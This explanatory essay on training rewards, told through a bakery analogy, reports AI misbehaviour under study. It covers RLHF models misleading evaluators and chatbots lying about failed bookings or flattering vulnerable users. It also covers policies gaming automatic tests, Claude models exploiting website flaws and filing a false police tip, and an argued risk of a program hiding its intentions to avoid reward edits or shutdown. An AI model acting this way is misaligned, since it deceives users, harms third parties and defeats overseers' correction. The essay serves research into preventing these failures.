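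When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, the models did get better at the tasks, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the problem. The same problem could arise in a bakery if the chef always checks the oven temperature and the ratio of fat to flour. The program would learn to get those two right, and its bad recipes would fail in ways the chef doesn't check.

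The models had only about 7 billion parameters and are now old. The evidence for programming is less direct than for reading, because the reward imitated people's habits instead of using their judgments. But the models fooled real people in all three experiments, which a test against a second reward model could not have shown.

### Training on users' approval

Developers can also collect feedback from the people who use a chatbot. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Another language model played most of the users, and the researchers designed the users' feedback to be exploitable. In one setting, users wanted to book a ticket but couldn't see that the booking tool had failed, and they tended to react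 badly to news of an error. The chatbot learned to report bookings it hadn't made. In a therapy-like setting, users wanted encouragement for harmful habits such as drug use, and the chatbot learned to give it.

Then the researchers made only 2% of the therapy users exploitable and gave them background descriptions that hinted at this. The chatbot learned to recognise these users and encourage their harmful habits, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity were no worse than before training. Adding safety data improved those scores but did little to stop the behaviour, even when safety data made up three quarters of the training data.

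The study used simulated users, so it shows what training does with such feedback but not how common the feedback is. Williams and colleagues think that paid raters are harder to exploit than users, because the chatbot usually has no information about the rater who will judge it and can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. A bakery with one chef lacks that protection, because every reward comes from the same person. The program can learn that this chef trusts French technique and never questions a recipe that mentions tempering.

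### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A similar problem reached ChatGPT users in a new version of the model GPT-4o, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, including rewards for correctness, safety and answers that users like. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, so the episode does not show how much the ratings alone contributed.

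OpenAI's tests before the release generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares the results, users seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' positive response, a decision it later called wrong.

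OpenAI's A/B tests measure, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the training had also rewarded. Such a test is unlikely to reveal that the ratings are misleading. The expert testers had no numbers to support their doubts, but they had spent time with the model and noticed something that the ratings did not show. This supports using experts, at least when they have seen the behaviour they are judging.

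OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over behaviour or personality problems even when A/B tests look good, and to giving more weight to hands-on testing.

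### Sycophancy in current models

Sycophancy is still widespread in 2026, but some models are much more sycophantic than others. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared 102 models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chat products of September 2026. Every model gave more considerations supporting the user than opposing them. The study found no trend towards more sycophancy over time. Counting considerations is a rough measure of sycophancy, because someone with a good plan deserves more support than opposition.

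*Pander Score* (2026) deals with this by keeping the claim the same and changing only the user's apparent opinion of it. The score measures how far the model's stated confidence in the claim moves with that opinion. Among current leading models, it ranged from about zero for Claude Fable 5 to +28 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, so a developer can almost eliminate this kind of sycophancy in conversation. But all 18 models went along with doubtful claims much more readily when the prompt was an instruction. A chef who tells the program to double the yoghurt may get less resistance than one who asks whether that would be a good idea.

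Newer models are not always less sycophantic. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) gave three successive generations of Google's Gemini models average sycophancy scores of 1.43, 1.83 and 1.48, so the third was about as sycophantic as the first. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own automated audit gave Claude Opus 5.5 an average of 1.60 on a scale from 1 to 10, slightly better than the 1.77 for Opus 5.

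These studies measure how much a model agrees with, praises or supports its user. Unlike the study by Wen and colleagues, they don't test whether a model's wrong answers get past a careful evaluator. A model could score well on all of them and still write a recipe whose faults the chef can't see.

### Ways to help the evaluator

The simplest remedy is to give evaluators more time. In the reading task, people with three minutes accepted most of the wrong answers after RLHF. The correct answers in that dataset came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so people could find the truth when they had enough time and the whole passage. But one of the two reward models for that task was also trained on judgements made without a time limit, and using it in RLHF still produced misleading arguments. In programming, evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF,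 an average of 558 seconds compared with 540, and still made more mistakes. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit, so they did not measure how much more time people would have needed. For the chef, extra time can't supply facts that aren't in the recipe, such as how acidic the yoghurt is.

Even with tools, evaluators can miss errors. The students could run each program and write their own tests, but they still accepted nearly half of the wrong programs after RLHF. The dataset's own tests, about 34 per problem, did catch the errors, so the students needed better tests as well as the ability to run them. Sharma and colleagues deliberately kept their crowd-workers from looking anything up, so we don't know how many of the false answers a quick search would have exposed.

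A second model can point out faults that a person would miss. Lang and Forré review several studies in which this worked. Criticism written by a model helped people find flaws in summaries. In reading tasks, people judged more accurately after two models argued for opposite answers, and training the models to argue more persuasively improved the judgements further. Wen and colleagues caution that most research on this kind of help has not tested it on subtle, misleading errors.

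In a reading task, the assistant can quote a sentence and the judge can check it against the passage. A critic can warn the chef that the yoghurt will use up the baking powder, but the recipe doesn't contain the evidence to settle the matter, so the chef has to decide whether to trust the critic.

A second model can also filter the training data. Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations, which often reduced the harm, but no version of the filter worked best in every case. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to earn approval more subtly, by talking users out of booking. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

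There is less evidence on better-qualified experts. Wen and colleagues did not compare evaluators of different ability. The crowd-workers' trouble with harder misconceptions suggests that knowledge would help, but Sharma and colleagues did not test any experts. To estimate what a perfect judge could achieve, they generated 4,096 answers to each misconception from a model instructed to be sycophantic, then compared the answer picked by Claude 2's reward model with the one picked by a judge that always preferred the truth. On the hardest misconceptions, the reward model's pick was still sycophantic about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for the perfect judge's. Better judgement could therefore make a large difference, although even a perfect judge can only choose from the answers it is given.

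Lang and colleagues suggest combining many low-effort judgements based on a partial view with a few higher-effort ones based on a full view. In the bakery, that would mean baking some of the recipes before the chef judges them.

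## Replacing the expert's forecast with observed or simulated outcomes

An expert who sees the outcome of an action before rating it is much harder to mislead than one who has to predict it, because a confident explanation won't make up for a result the expert can see is bad.

Developers can't carry out every action a model proposes to see what happens, so they need a more practical way to obtain outcomes. Researchers have tried simulating them and have proposed using real-world measurements. Developers can also carry out a few carefully chosen actions and use the results to check the expert's forecasts.

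### Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, simulate what happens after a chatbot gives advice and show the result to the evaluator before asking for a verdict. Their main test is an online shop. It works like this:

1. The shop offers three products of one type, such as televisions, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot can see every detail. The customer needs a particular feature, such as 8K resolution, but can't see which products have it.
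2. The customer questions the chatbot, then buys one of the products or nothing.
3. A language model acting as a "world model" works out the consequence, such as whether the television meets the requirement.
4. The evaluator, who now knows both the conversation and the outcome, says which of two such interactions was better.
5. These comparisons train the chatbot, either through a reward model or by DPO.

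Ordinary RLHF asks for the verdict without step 3, so the evaluator has to guess the outcome, and the chatbot can influence the guess. In the kitchen, let $t$ be whatever the program writes to promote recipe $x$, and let $q$ be the simulator's probabilities for the possible cakes:

$$\text{forecast verdict} = \sum_{s'} b(s' \mid x, t)\, r_E(s') \qquad\qquad \text{hindsight verdict} = \sum_{s'} q(s' \mid x)\, r_E(s')$$

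Only the chef's belief, $b$, depends on $t$. Suppose a risen cake is worth 1 and a flat one 0. The chef gives a recipe a 60% chance of rising, or 90% if it comes with a confident note, so the note raises the program's reward by 0.3. A simulator that takes only the ingredients and the method as input gives 50% with or without the note, so the note adds nothing to the reward. If the true rate is 70%, the simulator is less accurate than the chef was without the note, but the program can't change the simulator's estimate by adding a note. Liang and colleagues argue that hindsight helps even when the simulator makes mistakes, because those mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot told the user.

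Replacing the expert's forecast with observed or simulated outcomes protects against persuasion but not against all exploitation. The chatbot in the shop could change what it said about the televisions but could not design a new one, whereas a recipe program chooses $x$ as well as $t$. If the simulator overrates cakes made with vinegar, the program can exploit that error by adding vinegar to its recipes.

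In the simulated shop, ordinary RLHF steadily raised customers' satisfaction while their true benefit fell below zero. One chatbot trained this way said that two televisions had 8K resolution when none did. When training used hindsight, satisfaction and true benefit rose together, and the chatbot correctly said that no television had 8K resolution. Chatbots that recommended restaurants and university courses showed the same pattern. Some of the honesty carried over to other tasks. On a separate test for made-up facts, a model trained only on the shop scored 0.50 with hindsight and 0.43 with ordinary RLHF, compared with 0.44 before either training.

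Liang and colleagues then tested two of the trained chatbots on 200 people. Each person had a requirement, questioned one of the chatbots, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

The researchers also calculated each person's true utility. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $500 when a suitable television cost $400 scored 0.8.

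| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback (RLHF) | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Customers of the RLHF chatbot did worse on average than if they had bought nothing, but a developer who looked only at the first ratings would have called it equal to the hindsight chatbot. Customers' first ratings of the hindsight chatbot correlated significantly with how well they had done, but first ratings of the RLHF chatbot did not.

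This is good evidence that real people can't reliably rate advice before they see where it leads. It is weaker evidence about training on human feedback, because neither chatbot was trained on any. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters served as both the evaluator for the two chatbots and the world model, so the "RLHF" chatbot learned from that model's forecasts.

The outcome was also unusually easy to simulate, because the world model only had to reveal whether a television has 8K resolution, a fact already in a table. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query may not be enough when consequences unfold over many stages. For a recipe, there is no table to consult before the cake is baked, so the world model would have to predict what the oven does to the batter, which is the knowledge the loop lacked in the first place.

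### Language models as simulated environments

A general-purpose language model might supply some of that knowledge. Li, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, used OpenAI's o4-mini to stand in for the software that an office assistant or a customer-service program would operate. The model received a description of the software tools, one example of a completed task and everything the policy had done so far, then predicted what the software would return, including error messages. At the end it also labelled the policy's attempt a success or a failure, so it supplied both the next state and the reward.

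The trained policies improved on tests that used working software. On a set of office tasks, reinforcement learning in the simulated environment raised one 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 42.6 to 49.6. On airline and shop customer service, it raised two models' scores by 1.7 and 2.7 points. Most of their progress had come earlier, from imitating complete examples generated by stronger models. One rose from 23.8 to 49.3 after imitation, then to 51.0 after reinforcement learning.

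Office software suits this approach because its responses are text in a predictable format. If the example doesn't include a customer's record, the simulator can invent a plausible name and address, and the policy can practise on those as well as it could on real ones. For the bakery, an invented cake is useful only if it resembles the real one.

Simulators can also learn from recorded experience. The Decoder's *LLMs could serve as world models for training AI agents, study finds* describes small language models that predicted text-based household and laboratory worlds almost perfectly after training on about 20,000 recorded attempts. The simulator for a more open-ended shopping site was still improving as the researchers added data. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) argues that wherever real trials are costly or risky, a learned simulator should stand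 between the program and the world, so the program can reuse what past trials revealed. But somebody has to run those trials first, and a bakery has far fewer than 20,000 recorded bakes.

Recordings can mislead if they contain only successes. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes simulators trained on 10,000 recorded moments of a robot walking, none of which was a fall. The simulators predicted new recordings accurately. Policies that learned to walk inside them fell in at most 0.2% of episodes there, but in all 80 episodes of physics-based tests. Training had led the policies into movements very different from any in the recordings, and the simulators still predicted that the robot would stay up.

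A language model may have a similar gap in its knowledge of baking. Cookbooks contain recipes that worked, so it has probably read far more successful recipes than accounts of how cakes sank. Accuracy on published recipes would not show that it can recognise a new recipe that would fail.

Simulated people have a different weakness, which Yu, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) examine in *One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough*. When a policy learns to deal with users by practising on a single language model, the model keeps giving its most typical replies, and the policy learns a narrow strategy that works on those. For example, if a simulated customer gives in whenever offered a free coffee, the policy will offer everyone coffee. Yu and colleagues call this simulator collapse, and find that these policies do poorly with other simulators and with real users.

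One proposed remedy has the simulator describe a range of possible replies and then draws a reply from that range, which raised success with unfamiliar simulators by up to 9%. The other trains the policy against a group of simulators that also keep learning, which raised success by up to 14%. A study with real users found similar gains.

In *LOGIGEN* (2026), a policy trained against a simulated user whose replies varied little kept earning high rewards while its results with a different simulator got worse, so the training rewards didn't reveal the problem. A more varied simulated user prevented the decline. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) notes that simulated users are often sycophantic, so a policy can learn to win their approval without completing the task.

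A fixed simulator can still be useful if it resembles real people closely enough. *MIMESIS* (2026) trained one on human conversations and 13 realistic patterns of behaviour. Across eight environments, policies trained with this simulator did better than those trained with GPT-5.5 as the user when tested on each of nine unfamiliar user models. These users were also simulated, so this is weaker evidence than the human study by Yu and colleagues. But it suggests that the problems with fixed simulators come more from unrealistic and repetitive users than from keeping the simulator fixed.

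Simulators also make errors that don't involve people. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models acting as environments invent facts, contradict themselves and lose track of the current state, which corrupts the reward. For example, a model simulating a kitchen might describe the oven as on halfway through, even though it is off.

Silver and Sutton also want programs to plan with a world model, but to keep correcting that model from real experience. The recipe program would therefore need regular results from real cakes to correct its simulated oven.

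### Rewards built from measurements

Real outcomes don't always need a person to judge them. Silver and Sutton point out that many measurements could serve as rewards, such as exam results, energy use, sales and heart rates. A program that teaches Spanish could use the pupil's exam marks as its reward, and one that looks for strong materials could use measurements of their strength.

No single number covers everything a person wants, so they suggest letting the user steer the choice. A neural network would take in what happens between the program, the user and the environment, and turn it into a reward that suits the user's goal. The simplest version is a weighted sum:

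$$r = \sum_i w_i(g)\, m_i$$

Here $m_i$ is a measurement and $w_i(g)$ is its weight for goal $g$. If the bakery asks for a cake that keeps well, the reward might put a weight of 0.8 on moisture after three days and 0.2 on height. The program then adjusts its recipes to increase that weighted sum. When customers complain that the cakes are heavy, the network shifts some weight from moisture to height, and the program continues adjusting its recipes using the new weights.

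The scheme therefore has two levels. The program improves frequently using measurements, and people occasionally correct what it is aiming for by reporting how satisfied they are with the outcomes, rather than by forecasting them. Silver and Sutton hope that a small amount of human feedback can guide a large amount of learning.

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI alignment, replied in 2025 that this leaves the main problem unsolved. A program can use coercion to improve measurements, just as it can to improve reports of happiness. A very capable program rewarded for a user's fitness might earn the most reward by forcing the user to exercise forever under threat of death. Adding sleep and heart rate to the sum, or changing the weights, would not remove the incentive to coerce. Byrnes compares the range of possible rewards to a snake pit with a hundred dimensions. A clever method for choosing among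 combinations doesn't help if every one of them leads a capable program to do something terrible.

Silver partly answered this in a podcast interview, where he said that a program that received signals of human distress would change course once its actions started to upset people. He added that much research remained to be done. Byrnes objects that the correction may come too late, because a program that plans well enough can foresee that people will edit its reward or switch it off, and can plan around that, for example by hiding what it intends to do.

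A program may also end up pursuing something other than what its reward measures. Byrnes gives the example of people who avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicts, although the drug would strongly reward them. Some take medicines that block its effect. A program could similarly resist a change to its reward because the change conflicts with what it already pursues.

How much this matters depends on what the program can do. Byrnes accepts that finding and fixing faults works for present systems and will keep working for some time. It should work for a program that only writes recipes, since the bakery can read each one and change the weights before anyone bakes from it. But Silver and Sutton are describing programs that act in the world on their own for years, and they give no reason to expect that feedback will always arrive before serious harm. Byrnes has not proved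 that every possible combination of measurements is dangerous, and thinks a safe reward probably exists, though nobody knows how to write it. But he has the better argument on the narrower question of whether user feedback makes the scheme safe however capable the program is.

### When policies exploit automatic tests

Policies don't need long-term plans to exploit a measurement. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long programming projects, cites reports from 2025 of leading models earning rewards on coding and optimisation tasks without doing the work. This was reported even though programming should be a favourable case for measuring outcomes, since running the code tests whether it works.

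Tests for code check a sample of what the code should do. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) distinguishes two ways they mislead a policy in training: false negatives, which penalise correct programs, and false positives, which reward wrong ones. Some false positives happen by accident because the tests cover too little. Others happen because the policy finds a way round the task, for example by fetching the official solution from the internet.

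*Gaia2* (2026) describes an agent that researchers trained with an automatic verifier that relied partly on a language model. On search tasks, the agent learned to fill its answers with increasingly long and complicated code, which overwhelmed the language model and led it to accept wrong answers. The researchers stopped this by adding a check on the style of the answer.

*Multi-step SWE* treats the code it tests as a possible attack. Its verifier rebuilds each program from source, runs it without permission to write the reward or read the expected answers, and gives zero reward if the tests don't run to the end. Since some official tests are public, the verifier also runs altered versions whose answers the agent has never seen. During development, *Multi-step SWE* also tested its verifiers against submissions designed to pass without doing the work.

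These repairs are easier than correcting a chef's beliefs, because a developer can reproduce the fault and test the fix. They protect the test from tampering but don't ensure that it measures the right thing. If the bakery rewards height, for example, the program could specify a narrower tin so that the same batter makes a taller cake. The ruler would correctly measure a real cake, but no customer would be better off. As with the chef, we can separate belief error from scoring error. Measurement removes the first but leaves the second, which now comes from whoever chose what to measure.

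### The cost of real trials

Real trials use up ingredients and time, and their mistakes can also affect people who never agreed to take part. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes what its Claude models did on real websites. Some exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and others worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Several of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact, and it has notified each agency.

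In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a police tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" nearby, although the page gave no description. Its instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. The tip was marked as spam. Philadelphia police called it unacceptable that detecting and reporting the tip took more than two months.

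Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. The behaviour occurred in tests and internal use rather than in an improvement loop, but a loop that learned on live websites would carry the same risk on every trial. It would therefore need monitoring, which may cost more than the trials themselves.

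A trial can be unsafe even when it is called a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four evaluations in which Claude had been told it was in a simulation, but a configuration error connected it to the open internet and it gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

The expert is still needed to decide which trials are safe to run, because that decision comes before the outcome. A chef who can't tell from a recipe whether a lemon cake will be excellent or just good can still spot a filling that would leave raw egg in the middle.

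### Screening a hundred recipes and baking five

The bakery can combine the chef's cheap forecasts with results from a few real cakes. It may first want to follow *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL* (2025), which recommends building a cheap, rough simulator to find faults in the whole process before collecting real data. A language model that invents tasting marks would be enough, since the bakery only needs to check that the software records them properly.

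Then, for each batch of 100 recipes:

1. The chef strikes out anything unsafe and writes down, for every other recipe, the mark out of ten that the chef expects to give the cake.
2. The bakery bakes the three recipes with the highest expected marks and two others picked at random.
3. The chef and 20 customers taste the five cakes and mark them, without knowing which recipe is which.
4. The bakery compares the marks with the forecasts.

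The results, with invented numbers, might look like this:

| Recipe | How the bakery chose it | Chef's expected mark | Chef's mark after tasting | Customers' average | Belief error | Scoring error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buttermilk | Top three | 8.8 | 8.4 | 8.2 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| Yoghurt | Top three | 8.6 | 6.2 | 6.0 | +2.4 | +0.2 |
| Yoghurt and almond | Top three | 8.5 | 6.5 | 6.4 | +2.0 | +0.1 |
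| Plain butter | Random | 6.5 | 6.3 | 6.2 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| Olive oil | Random | 5.0 | 6.4 | 7.9 | −1.4 | −1.5 |

Belief error is the chef's expected mark minus the chef's mark after tasting, and scoring error is the chef's mark after tasting minus the customers' average. (If the chef is wrong on both counts, this split puts the interaction under belief error, whereas the earlier formula put it under scoring error.)

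The chef's expected marks are only about 0.5 too high on average because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. The average size of the errors is 1.7, far more than the gaps between the chef's three favourites, so the chef's order for those three means very little.

The two yoghurt cakes disappointed the chef as much as the customers, so the error was in the chef's prediction rather than the chef's taste. The chef liked the olive-oil cake more than expected, but still much less than the customers did. Tasting more olive-oil cakes would correct the chef's forecasts but wouldn't make the chef a good judge of such cakes, so the bakery should use the customers' marks for those recipes.

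Before lowering the chef's forecasts for all yoghurt recipes by two points, the bakery should bake one picked at random. The ones it has already baked were chosen because the chef rated them highly, and the highest forecasts in any batch tend to be overestimates. The bakery should also bake another olive-oil recipe before correcting those forecasts, because it has only one result so far.

The customers' marks are uncertain too. If individual marks have a standard deviation of 1.5, the average of 20 has a standard error of about 0.34. The buttermilk cake's lead of 0.3 over the olive-oil cake could easily be luck, but errors of two points are much too large to be luck. A single bake can also go wrong by accident, so a surprising result is worth checking by baking the cake again.

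Five cakes are few, but they add a lot to the chef's judgement. Suppose that true quality and the chef's forecasts follow bell curves, and that tasting reveals true quality exactly. The table gives the expected quality of the bakery's final choice from 100 recipes, in standard deviations above the average recipe:

| Correlation between the chef's forecasts and true quality | Choose the chef's favourite without baking | Bake the chef's top five and keep the best |
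|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

Without a chef, baking five random recipes and keeping the best would give 1.2, and baking all hundred would give 2.5. With a correlation of 0.5, relying on the chef alone therefore does about as well as baking five random recipes. Baking the chef's five favourites and keeping the best gives 2.0, four fifths of what baking all hundred would. Replacing two of the favourites with random recipes lowers the result slightly, to about 1.9, but lets the bakery test recipes that the chef would have rejected, such as the olive-oil cake.

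One batch is too small to estimate the chef's correlation. After ten batches, the bakery will have baked twenty random recipes, and if the correlation among those is 0.5, the true figure could still be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The bakery can reuse its results if it keeps them. *SimVerity* (2026) stores the outcomes of physical trials and later compares a second simulator's verdicts with them, without running the trials again. The bakery could likewise ask a second chef or a language model to predict how the cakes it has already baked turned out, provided that the new forecaster hasn't seen the results.

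Past results can also show which five cakes to bake next. *SimFusion* (2026) tests self-driving software with two simulators, one of which needs much less compute than the other. The two agreed in 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for another, mostly where nothing went wrong. When they disagreed, the lighter simulator had usually missed a failure. The researchers trained a model to predict from the details of a scenario whether the simulators would agree, and used the heavier one only where it was likely to change the result. Similarly, once the bakery knows that the chef forecasts butter cakes well and yoghurt cakes badly, it can bake fewer butter cakes and more yoghurt cakes.

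The bakery should still bake some recipes chosen at random, because the program will eventually try ingredients that neither the chef nor the records cover. Baking them also shows whether the chef's screening is still worthwhile. If the random cakes score as well as the ones the chef picked over several batches, the chef's forecasts are no longer helping to choose between recipes, and the bakery would do better to spend the chef's fee on more cakes.
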